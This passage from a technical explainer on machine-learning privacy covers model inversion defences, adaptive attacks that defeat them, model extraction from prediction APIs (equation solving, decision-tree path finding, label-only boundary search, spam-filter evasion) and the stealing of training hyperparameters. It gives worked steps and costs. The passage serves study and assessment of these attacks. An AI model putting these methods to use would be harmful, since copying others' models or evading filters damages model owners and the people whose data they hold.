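An attacker with the parameters can ignore the interface, so other defences change how the owner trains the model. Some are designed to limit how much the network's internal numbers depend on the input. MID adds a penalty on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. BiDO penalises dependence between the image and the network's inner layers while rewarding dependence between those layers and the label. TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private photographs. MIDRE erases random parts of the photographs during training.

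These defences lower attack accuracy, but possibly not for the stated reason. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports BiDO's dependence measure for four layers of a FaceScrub network. The measure was about 72 in every layer without a defence and about 74 with BiDO. When the researchers changed BiDO's settings, the measure fell to between 1 and 9 in the first three layers, but attack accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

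That is good evidence against the measure but weaker evidence against the idea behind it. The measure was 9 in the third layer but still 72 in the fourth. The fourth layer computes its numbers only from the third, so it cannot contain more information about the photograph. The measure therefore does not reflect the amount of information, and the experiment leaves open whether a real reduction in information would help.

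The scores from Ho and colleagues' judge, Gemini, raise another doubt. On a 101-layer network, TL-DMI cut the standard evaluator's score from 85% to 34%, but Gemini's only from 29% to 25%. The defence may mainly have stopped patterns that fool the target model from also fooling the evaluator.

Another group of defences obstructs the attacker's search. Training normally aims for a confidence of 1 in the correct name and 0 in the others. Negative label smoothing instead aims for, say, 1.05 in the correct name and slightly below 0 in the others. The network can never reach these targets, so training makes it more and more overconfident, and its confidence becomes a poor guide for the attacker. RoLSS removes skip connections from the last stage of the network. These are shortcuts that carry numbers past a layer and help gradients flow back to the image. A milder version, RoLSS-SSF, only weakens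 them.

Trap-MID trains the model with a hidden pattern for each name as a decoy, so that any image with Anna's pattern gets the label "Anna". An attacker who follows the gradient should find the pattern instead of Anna's face, because the pattern is easier to reach.

Differential privacy has the firmest guarantee, but in face recognition it can protect each photograph without protecting the person's face. It limits the effect of one record, and Anna contributed seven. The limit of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for one photograph becomes $e^{7\varepsilon}$ for all seven, which is about 1,100 for ε = 1. All seven show her face, so the classifier can still learn it. The company could instead treat everything from one person as a single record, but a strong guarantee would then make the classifier almost the same with or without Anna's photographs, so it could hardly recognise her.

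The smoothing study included networks trained with the usual method for differential privacy, which limits each photograph's influence on the gradient and adds noise. With the least noise, attack success was 44% and the network's accuracy was 97.3%. Attack success fell to 17% only when accuracy had dropped to 61.7%, so some of the protection came from having a worse classifier. Even these networks had an ε above three million, which made the formal guarantee meaningless.

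### Attacking the defended networks again

Smith and colleagues tested whether such defences still work after a small change to the attack. They trained networks under 13 conditions: no defence, eight published defences, three common training methods and one method built to test a theory. They used two network designs and two datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA, and targeted 100 people per network. They ran the standard Plug & Play attack on each network, along with two variants that took steps ten times as large. One variant used the plain logarithmic loss, and the other used the loss that aims for a confidence above 1, an idea borrowed from negative label smoothing.

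The table gives results for 152-layer networks trained on FaceScrub. The last column shows the results from using a different evaluator on the images from the standard attack.

| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Standard attack | Best of three attacks | Standard attack, second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% |
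| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 47.0% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% | 35.0% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
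| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The modified attack succeeded more than two thirds of the time against negative label smoothing, which had seemed to stop nearly nine attacks in ten. It scored higher against Trap-MID than the standard attack did against the undefended network. MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs and is meant only to improve accuracy, gave little protection, although it had seemed to protect privacy as well.

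Choosing the best of three attacks means that no score can fall, so the rise in 25 of 26 scores for this network design is less impressive than it sounds. The rise from 3.9% to 4.5% for RoLSS-SSF on CelebA may be due to chance. The large increases are not, but they did not appear everywhere. On CelebA, the score for negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while the score for the undefended network rose from 45.9% to 69.5%, so the defence looked better after the attack improved.

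The same changes usually made IF-GMI worse. Its score against the undefended network fell from 97.6% to 90.8% with one variant and 78.1% with the other, but its score against negative label smoothing rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. An adaptive attack has to suit both the defence and the original attack. Struppek and colleagues, who proposed negative label smoothing, had tried the plain logarithmic loss and larger steps, but never together, so they missed the weakness despite testing fairly carefully.

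The last column shows how much the score depends on the evaluator. Smith and colleagues made the second evaluator using adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly to cause an error and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. This discourages the network from relying on patterns that people can't see. For the undefended network, the new evaluator nearly halved the score, as one would expect if many successes were false positives. For the network with stronger adversarial training, it raised the score on the same images from 43.0% to 90.1%.

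Smith and colleagues interpret the 90.1% as leakage that the standard evaluator had missed. It could also be an overestimate, since the target and the second evaluator were trained in the same way and may make the same errors. A third measure, which used a separate face-recognition network to compare the reconstructed faces with the person's real photographs, doesn't show which interpretation is right. By that measure, faces from the network with stronger adversarial training were slightly further from the real ones than faces from the undefended network. Human judges could have decided between the two interpretations, but the study didn't use any.

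### Does privacy cost robustness?

Smith and colleagues think a network's reliance on non-robust features explains most of these results. These are patterns that help the network identify people in new photographs, but humans can't see them and tiny changes can destroy them. In July, the same three researchers had argued in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* that defences work by making a network rely on these features, because an attacker who recovers them gets nothing that looks like a face. This reliance also makes the network easier to fool with small changes to a photograph.

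Their best evidence comes from an experiment with anti-adversarial training, a method they designed that rewards a network for changing its answer when someone adds an imperceptible pattern to its input. They trained ten networks and applied the method to a random half. Attack accuracy averaged 84% without it and 6.5% with it. The modified attacks in the later study did no better. So pushing a network towards non-robust features does reduce leakage, at least to attacks that follow gradients, which were the only kind in these comparisons.

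The method made networks extremely sensitive to small changes in their input. In the later study, changing each pixel by up to 0.00001 cut the accuracy of one such network from 94% to 12%. An ordinary image file, with its 256 brightness levels, cannot store so small a change. Smith and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical defence.

A broader claim is that every defence must reduce a network's robustness. The July study's formula for predicting attack accuracy from robustness explained about 95% of the variation, but only across 18 networks, which were either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. Across 32 networks trained with other methods, the same formula explained about 32%. After Smith and colleagues refitted it to their own undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI networks and used the stronger attacks and the second evaluator, it explained 74% of the variation in the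 other 32, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of evaluator, because one trained for robustness is likely to favour images from robust networks.

Individual pairs of networks fit the theory less well. These four are again 152-layer networks trained on FaceScrub:

| Training | Accuracy, unchanged photographs | Accuracy, changes up to 0.0005 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.0025 | Best of three attacks |
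|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 85.3% | 5.4% | 96.9% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 85.0% | 3.9% | 70.4% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 0% | 0% | 87.3% |

TL-DMI and Trap-MID were equally fragile, but Trap-MID leaked almost twice as much. A network can therefore lose robustness without gaining much privacy. MIDRE was about as accurate and as robust as the undefended network, but attack accuracy against it was 26 points lower. The gap was about 20 points with the second evaluator, and also with IF-GMI. Smith and colleagues ask whether any practical defence can reduce leakage without giving up robustness, and random erasing seems to do so modestly on this network. However, a better attack might close the gap, and the same defence lowered the model's own accuracy by 9 points on CelebA.

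Certified smoothing makes answers more robust and lowers attack success, but it only changes what the interface returns. A white-box attacker can still invert the underlying network as before, so smoothing isn't really another exception. Robustness is a useful warning sign when an owner can't run many attacks, but it can't replace them.

### A procedure for a sound test

An assessor can overstate leakage by counting false positives, or understate it by using a weak attack. The assessor can't assume that these errors cancel out, because a defence may change both. The following procedure treats them separately.

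1. Write down what each class represents. If it is one person, test for a likeness of that person. If it is a mixed group, a convincing face proves nothing about anyone in it.

2. Train an undefended network with the same design and photographs, and run every attack on both versions. Record the accuracy of each on new photographs, since a worse classifier often leaks less without any defence.

3. Vary the loss and the step size together, and use at least two different attacks. Include one that doesn't follow gradients, because some defences only obstruct the gradient. For a decoy, try an attack that avoids the planted pattern. Report the best result for each network.

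4. Check the target model's confidence in the final images. If it is low, the search failed, and the result is no evidence of privacy. If it is high but the faces are wrong, the search may have found a decoy or a misleading pattern.

5. Mix the reconstructions with real photographs of the intended people, photographs of lookalikes, and generated faces made without the target model. Have people judge a sample without knowing which is which. Use their verdicts to measure the error rates of any automatic judge, and correct its score with the formula above.

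6. Score the same images with at least two evaluators that had different training. If one gives 43% and the other 90%, report both figures and have people examine the images on which they disagree.

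## Copying a model by solving for its parameters

The SMILE attack avoided most queries to the target model by training a copy and inverting that. For some simple models, an attacker can get a near-perfect copy with school algebra and no training. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 on the types of model that commercial services then sold. Their paper won a Test of Time Award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Co-author Thomas Ristenpart said in the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026) that the issue "has remained a key challenge for modern AI systems".

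### One equation per query

Logistic regression is the two-class relative of the softmax model. It adds up the weighted inputs and a constant, called the offset, to get a total $z = w \cdot x + \beta$, and turns the total into a confidence value with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the last step:

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the right-hand side, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. A model with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough to find them all.

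Take a model with two features, hidden weights of 2 and −1, and a hidden offset of 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Confidence returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The logarithms in the table are rounded. Without that rounding, an attacker using these four-decimal confidence values would get 1.999 and −1.000, and confidence values with more decimals would give a closer result.

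Each query has to add new information. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would return totals of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which show that the two weights add up to 1 but not what each weight is. Random inputs almost never line up like this, so the attacker can pick all the queries in advance and send them in a single batch.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic regressions they had trained on six two-class data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target model on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price, 113 queries cost less than six cents. The cost depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

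### Two measures of agreement

Tramèr and colleagues score a copy by its error, which is 1 minus its fidelity, measured on two sets of inputs. The test error uses records that resemble the training data but were not used for training. The uniform error uses 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values, including combinations that would never occur in practice.

The test error matters most to someone who wants free predictions about ordinary cases. The uniform error matters more to an attacker who plans to send the model strange inputs, such as a disguised spam message. An assessor should report both, because neither is always the stricter test. One copy of a spam-detecting decision tree agreed with its target on all the random inputs but on only 87.2% of the test records, probably because random inputs rarely reached the branches that the copy had missed.

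A copy that agrees with its target on 10,000 random inputs may still differ from it on others. If the two disagreed on 0.03% of all inputs, a random sample of that size would show no disagreement about one time in twenty.

Both measures compare labels only. To compare confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the target returns 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04, and the copy returns 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04, the distance is 0.02.

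Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, compared copies with similar fidelity to the same target and found that they could differ considerably on other measures, including how fairly they treated different groups. A thief who plans to sell predictions from an approximate copy therefore can't assume that it will behave like the original in every way that customers care about, as a copy with the exact parameters would.

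### Several classes

A softmax model with $c$ classes has $c(d+1)$ parameters. Tramèr and colleagues write that the equations for these parameters are non-linear and have no analytic solution, so they solved them by optimisation. This is ordinary training with the target's confidence values in place of the true labels. With a penalty on large weights, the problem has a single minimum, so the search can't settle on a worse solution.

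One target was a softmax model that predicted a person's race from census data. It had 105 features, 5 classes and 530 parameters. A copy made with 265 queries agreed with the target on 99.96% of test records and 99.75% of random inputs. A copy made with 530 queries agreed on every test record and every random input.

An attacker could have managed with 106. As *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) sets out, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is linear in the input:

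$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j)$$

If the staff classifier returns 0.50 for Anna and 0.20 for Boris on an all-black image, where every pixel is 0, then the difference between their two constants is ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. One query gives such an equation for every pair of names, so $d + 1$ queries are enough however many classes there are. The interface has to return all the confidence values, with none rounded to zero. The attacker learns only the differences between the weights, but these determine the answers, since adding the same amount to everyone's weights leaves every probability unchanged. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, likewise notes that only K − 1 of the K lists of weights are free.

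For the softmax version of the staff classifier, this comes to 10,305 queries, or about five dollars at Google's price. An attacker who estimates gradients pixel by pixel would need the same number of queries to take one step towards reconstructing one face.

The shortcut doesn't work for one-vs-rest, the other common multiclass model. This trains a separate yes-or-no model for each class, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The scaling mixes the classes in a way that logarithms don't undo, so the attacker needs optimisation. On the same census data, the copy of a one-vs-rest model reached 99.98% on both measures with 265 queries and 100% with 530.

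### A network with one hidden layer

The same optimisation works on a small neural network, but less reliably. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units on the census data. The network had 2,225 parameters: 105 × 20 weights and 20 constants in the hidden layer, and 20 × 5 weights and 5 constants in the output layer.

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test records | Agreement on random inputs |
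|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Each query returned five confidence values that add up to 1, so it gave four independent equations. Even the smallest attack therefore had about twice as many equations as unknowns, but its copy disagreed with the target on nearly 6% of random inputs. For a hidden-layer network, having enough equations doesn't guarantee a good copy, because the optimisation can settle in a local minimum instead of finding the best solution. More queries made the copies more accurate. Across all the multiclass data sets, an average of 5,410 queries gave a fidelity above 99.9%, and matching the target on every input tested took an average of 54,100.

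A copy this good may still have different parameters from the target. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the model's answers. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the copy.

### A model that stores its training data

Solving for the parameters of kernel logistic regression can reveal actual training records, because some of those records are among the parameters. The model computes the total for each class by comparing the input with stored training examples $x_r$, called representers:

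$$z_k = \sum_r \alpha_{k,r}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_r\rVert^2} + \beta_k$$

Suppose the model has one feature, one stored example at 3, a weight α of 2, γ = 1 and no offset. The inputs 2, 3 and 4 then give totals of 0.74, 2 and 0.74. The total peaks at the stored example, so an attacker can recover that training record by finding the peak.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a model trained on 64-pixel images of handwritten digits, 20 of which the model stored. The attacker knew the number of stored images and had to solve for 1,490 unknowns, of which 1,280 were pixel values. The attack started from random noise and used 5,000 queries, each returning ten confidence values, which gave 50,000 equations. Some of the extracted images clearly matched individual training digits. The paper prints five of the stored images beside their closest matches but gives no success rate for all 20, so the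 experiment shows that the leak is possible but not how complete it is.

A second model stored all 1,257 training images, but the attacker wrongly assumed it stored only ten. This time the extracted images resembled the average image of each digit, much as MI-Face produced a blend of one person's photographs.

The attack on the first model is more serious than ordinary model inversion because it recovers particular records. However, none of the commercial services offered kernel logistic regression at the time. An assessor should check whether the type of model under test keeps training records inside it, because anyone who steals such a model also gets those records.

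### Following the paths of a decision tree

In a decision tree, each input follows a path to an endpoint called a leaf, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence value. Small changes to an input usually don't change the output, so there are no useful equations to solve. But the confidence value often has several decimals and differs from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can use it to recognise which leaf an input reached.

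Tramèr and colleagues explain their path-finding attack with a tree that asks about an item's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour.

1. The attacker sends a red item of size 50. The label and confidence value identify the leaf, which they call leaf 2.
2. The attacker changes only the size. Size 0 leads to leaf 1 and size 100 to leaf 5, so the tree must split on size.
3. A binary search finds where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the interval. It places the thresholds at 40 and 60. Finding one to within 0.001 takes about 17 queries.
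4. The attacker returns to size 50 and tries the other colours. They all lead to other leaves, so leaf 2 contains only red items with sizes above 40 and up to 60.
5. Each new leaf becomes the starting point for another round, until there are none left to visit.

The attack can miss a split if the leaves on either side of it share a label and a confidence value. This happened often in a tree that predicted how people like their steak. The tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers.

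Incomplete queries avoided most of this problem. If a customer left out a feature, BigML followed the tree until it reached a question about that feature, and returned the prediction for that point. The response also listed the features involved, which revealed the next question. An attacker could send an empty query to learn the first question, fill in that feature to reach the next one, and copy the tree from the top down.

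Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that customers had published on BigML. They downloaded the trees and imitated the service's responses on their own computer. These five results show the range:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Complete queries only: fidelity | Queries | With incomplete queries: fidelity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 100% | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 |
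| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 92.5% | 3,652 | 100% | 4,013 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 87.2% | 42,324 | 99.7% | 21,808 |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 100% | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 100% | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 |

The fidelity figures are for test records. The tree for Bitcoin prices predicts a number instead of a class, and each leaf gives a different number, so the attacker could have recognised the leaves without confidence values.

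### The tests at BigML and Amazon

To test a live service, Tramèr and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records at BigML and put it up for sale as a black box. From a second account, they copied it exactly with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes, mostly spent waiting for BigML's answers. Without incomplete queries, the copy took 1,722 queries and 17 minutes. BigML let owners set the price of their models, and at the prices charged there, 1,150 queries would have cost between 12 cents and $5.75. Any customer who needed more than 1,150 predictions would have saved money by copying the model.

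Amazon sold predictions from logistic and softmax regression for a hundredth of a cent each. Tramèr and colleagues copied four models that they had trained there:

| Data | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
| Iris flowers | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Census income | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |

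All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. For every model except the digits model, Amazon first transformed the data, and the attacker had to work out how.

One of the transformations was quantile binning, which AWS's *Data Transformations Reference* describes as replacing each number with a label for the range it falls in. The service chooses the ranges so that each holds the same number of training values. For a person's age, the ranges might be under 26, 26 to 33, 33 to 41, 41 to 50, and over 50. The model has a separate weight for each range. If an attacker raises the age slightly from one query to the next, the confidence value stays constant within a range and jumps at its edge. The attacker can then find the exact edge with a binary search.

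The edges also give information about the training data. In this invented example, they show that a fifth of the people in the data were younger than 26.

The rest was easy because Amazon accepted incomplete queries and set every missing feature to zero. An empty query gave the offset alone, and a query with only an age gave the offset plus one weight. For a two-class model, the attacker could find each weight with one subtraction.

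AWS no longer accepts new users for the service, so new customers cannot repeat this test. But other services may share the design choices that caused the weaknesses.

### Copying a model from its labels

If a service returns only labels, the attacker can't write equations to solve for the parameters, but can still search for the boundary where the label changes. Lowd and Meek showed how to do this for linear classifiers in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their method requires one input with each label.

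Suppose the earlier model, with weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5, now answers "yes" when the total is above zero and "no" otherwise. The attacker knows that (1, 0) gives "yes" and (0, 1) gives "no".

1. Change the "yes" input into the "no" input one feature at a time. (0, 0) still gives "yes", but (0, 1) gives "no". Raising the second feature changed the answer, so its weight is negative. Call it −1.
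2. Search between 0 and 1 for the point where the answer changes. It is at (0, 0.5), so the total there is zero.
3. Raise the second feature by 1, to (0, 1.5). The total is now −1.
4. Raise the first feature until the answer changes back to "yes". This happens at 0.5. A change of 0.5 made up for a total of −1, so the weight of the first feature is 1/0.5 = 2.
5. Work out the offset from the boundary point: 2 × 0 − 0.5 + β = 0, so β = 0.5.

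The numbers match the hidden ones only because the second weight really was −1. A model with weights of 4 and −2 and an offset of 1 would give the same labels everywhere, so the attack can't distinguish the two models. It recovers the boundary exactly but not how quickly confidence rises on either side.

Lowd and Meek wanted to get spam past a filter, which doesn't require copying the whole filter. Their filters registered only whether each word was present or absent, so an attacker couldn't search for values in between. They proved that with such filters it can be computationally infeasible even to find out whether a given word could ever change the filter's decision. They also proved that an attacker can still find a way to get the spam through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes.

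In tests on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, the disguises did better than that guarantee, needing at most 1.5 times the minimum. For one type of filter, an attacker choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words typically changed 10 words after 119,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed 12 changes and 10,000 queries. These figures exclude the 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. A fidelity score would understate the danger, because the attacker succeeded while knowing little about most of the filter.

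Tramèr and colleagues ran the version for continuous features against their two-class models. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. It doesn't work on models with more than two classes, so they also tried training a copy on the returned labels. The best method was usually adaptive retraining. The attacker queries the model on random inputs, trains a copy on the answers, and then queries the model on inputs the copy is least certain about. These inputs lie near the copy's boundary and are the most likely to expose a mistake. The attacker retrains the copy with the new answers and repeats the process.

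| Target model | Average queries with confidence values | Average queries with labels only | Fidelity with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% on test records, 98.2% on random inputs |

For the networks, choosing queries near the boundary was hardly better than choosing them at random. The paper labels the networks' fidelity figures as error rates, but a 99% error rate would be inconsistent with its text.

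With the confidence values hidden, copying the softmax models took 100 times as many queries. For the largest model, the number rose from 650 to 65,000, which at Amazon's price raised the cost from 7 cents to $6.50. That increase offers little protection, but the owner is more likely to notice 65,000 queries than 650.

Later methods narrowed the gap for two-class models. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues kept track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and chose each query to rule out as many as possible. Each halving of the error then takes roughly the same number of extra queries. For a linear model with 64 features, they recovered the weights almost exactly from 900 labels, which would have cost 9 cents at Amazon. With confidence values, they would have needed 65 queries.

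Hiding confidence values seems to protect decision trees more, at least against path-finding. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran the 2016 attack without confidence values or incomplete queries on ten trees they had trained at BigML with its default settings. For the eight trees that predicted a class, the best fidelity ranged from 54% to 95%. Of the two that predicted a number, the attack copied one perfectly with 28,088 queries and failed to finish the other within the one-hour limit.

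The path-finding attack depends on telling a tree's leaves apart, so it was bound to do badly when many of them gave the same answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that a method designed for labels copied trees about as efficiently as the earlier attacks did with the extra information. An owner who tests a tree only against path-finding could therefore conclude too quickly that it is safe.

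### When a service explains its answers

A service that hides confidence values may still explain its answers to customers, and these explanations can reveal just as much. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives the smallest change to an input that would have changed the answer. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved them if their income had been £2,000 higher.

In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use such explanations to copy trees exactly. Suppose a tree has two features, each between 0 and 1. The attacker queries the middle, (0.5, 0.5), and learns that the nearest input with a different answer is (0.5, 0.4). The tree must therefore split on the second feature at 0.4. The attacker divides the square along that line and repeats the process in each part, stopping in any part that contains no input with a different answer.

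This also works on random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that an attacker could get only a rough copy of such a model. The attack works only if the service finds the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely allow this.

Magara and colleagues studied two more common tools, LIME and SHAP, which rank the features that influenced an answer. LIME also reports the range each numeric feature's value fell into. An earlier attack had used these explanations to decide which queries to send next. Magara and colleagues tested the rankings and the ranges separately. The rankings were no more useful than picking features at random, but the edges of LIME's ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points on models with continuous features.

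Those edges contain no information about the target model, though. By default they are the quartiles of some background data, and an attacker with similar data can compute almost the same ones. One attack did this without requesting any explanations, so withholding LIME's edges would not have stopped it. It scored 7 points higher on average than the earlier attack did with those edges. Part of that gain came from better searching, including a search between inputs with opposite labels like the one in Lowd and Meek's attack.

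### What the attacker already knew

In nearly all these attacks, the attacker knows what type of model is behind the interface. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists this as a requirement for solving equations, and Magara and colleagues still assumed it in November 2026. A wrong guess can mean more queries and a less accurate copy. Tramèr and colleagues copied their softmax model of the census data a second time, assuming it was a network with 1,000 hidden units. With ten times as many queries, this copy agreed with the target on 99.5% of labels, compared with 100% for the copy of the right type, and its confidence values were about 100,000 times further off.

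An attacker who doesn't know the model's type can fit several types to the same set of answers and keep the copy that agrees best with the model on further queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on Amazon's service, whose documentation was incomplete, and found that it used softmax rather than one-vs-rest. Keeping the type secret is therefore weak protection when there are only a few candidates, though it is stronger when the candidates are networks with many possible designs.

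The attacker also knew the features and their ranges, and could send any combination of values. Services usually had to publish the features so customers could use the model. But a service that accepts only a photograph or a document, and computes the features itself, is harder to attack with hand-picked inputs.

The largest gap in the evidence is that it covers only small networks. None of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues copied had more than 2,225 parameters. The multilayer perceptron that Fredrikson and colleagues trained on 40 faces had 3,000 hidden units and about 31 million parameters, and even that is small by later standards. At five queries per parameter, copying it would take 155 million queries and cost about $78,000 at Google's price. Tramèr and colleagues did not show that the optimisation would still find a good copy at that size.

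## Recovering the settings a model was trained with

An attacker who has copied or downloaded a model's weights still doesn't know how its owner trained it. Wang and Gong showed that anyone who also has the training data can work out one of the settings, the penalty strength λ, from the weights. The standard way of choosing λ is cross-validation, which splits the data into parts (say five), trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. With seven candidate values of λ, that takes 35 rounds of training, while someone who already knows λ needs only one.

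### Many equations in one unknown

At the minimum of loss + λ × penalty, the total has a slope of zero for every weight:

$$b + \lambda a = 0$$

Here $b$ lists the slopes of the loss, one per weight, and $a$ lists the slopes of the penalty. The attacker can compute both from the weights and the training data, so each weight gives one equation for λ. If training stopped slightly short of the minimum, the equations disagree a little. The attack therefore uses least squares, which picks the λ that makes the sum of the squares of $b_i + \lambda a_i$ as small as possible:

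$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The hat marks λ̂ as the attacker's estimate.

Ridge regression is a simple example. It predicts a number from weighted features, with the squared error as its loss and the sum of the squared weights as its penalty. For one feature, no constant term, λ = 1 and two training records with x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 2), the loss plus the penalty is $(1-w)^2 + (2-2w)^2 + w^2$. Its slope, $10(w-1) + 2w$, is zero at $w = 5/6$.

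The attacker has the two records and the weight but not λ. The slope of the loss is 10 × (5/6 − 1) = −5/3, and the slope of the penalty is 2 × 5/6 = 5/3, so λ̂ is exactly 1. For any other weight, the formula comes to 5/w − 5:

| Weight the attacker sees | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| 5/6, exact | 1.00 |
| 0.83, rounded to two decimals | 1.02 |
| 0.8, rounded to one decimal | 1.25 |
| 0.7, because training stopped early | 2.14 |

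Wang and Gong prove that the estimate is exact when the weights are at a minimum, and that a small error in the weights causes a proportional error in λ̂. In the example, the factor is −7.2, the slope of 5/w at 5/6. The weight 0.83 is too low by 0.0033, so the predicted error is 0.024, which matches the true error. The weight 0.8 is too low by ten times as much. Its predicted error is 0.24 and its true error is 0.25, because the proportion holds only for small errors.

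The last row matters for neural networks. If the weights start at zero and training stops early, they end up too small, and the attack overestimates the penalty's strength.

### Why the attacker needs the training data

An attacker with only the first of the two records would compute a slope of −1/3 for the loss and estimate λ at 0.2. The attack depends on having the training data, so it is of little use to a stranger who wants to learn about the people in that data. The likely attacker is the customer who uploaded the data, so the harm is commercial. An assessor can rule the attack out if nobody outside the organisation has the training data.

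The attacker also has to know exactly what the training program minimised. LASSO, a relative of ridge regression, penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. In the example, a weight of 5/6 could come from ridge regression with λ = 1 or from LASSO with λ = 1.67, and the attacker can't tell which from the weight alone. Wang and Gong acknowledge that their attack fails when the algorithm is unknown, and that recovering both the algorithm and λ may sometimes be impossible. The attacker also has to know how the loss is scaled. If a service averages the loss over 100 records and the attacker assumes that it adds them up, the estimate of λ will be 100 times too large.

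### Tests on six datasets

Wang and Gong tested the attack on three datasets for predicting numbers and three for classification. The smallest had 100 records with 4 features each, and the largest had 45,210 records with 16. They trained models with seven values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000, then tried to recover each value. For the regression methods, the estimates were off by less than 0.01%.

Ridge regression gave the most accurate results because a formula finds its exact minimum, whereas most of the other methods search for a minimum and stop close to it. When the researchers changed one weight of a ridge model, the error in λ̂ grew as the theorem predicts, at first in proportion to the change and then faster. The attack also stayed accurate when they first stole the weights by solving equations, as they would need to against a black-box service.

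LASSO penalizes the absolute value of each weight, which has no slope at zero, so the attack skips every weight that is zero. In the example, a λ of 10 or more would make the only weight zero, and the attack would have no equation left to solve. Elastic Net combines the absolute-value and squared penalties and has two hyperparameters, so the attack solves the same set of equations for two unknowns.

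### Saving money at Amazon

The commercial use of the attack is to pay for tuning on a small sample and then train on everything. Wang and Gong tried this on Amazon Machine Learning with a logistic regression model of bank customers. They used half of the 45,210 records for training and compared three ways of getting a model:

| Method | Cost | Relative accuracy error |
|---|---|---|
| Tune and train on all the training data | $1.02 | baseline |
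| Tune and train on 15% of it | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Tune on 3%, steal λ, retrain on everything | $0.16 | 0.92% |

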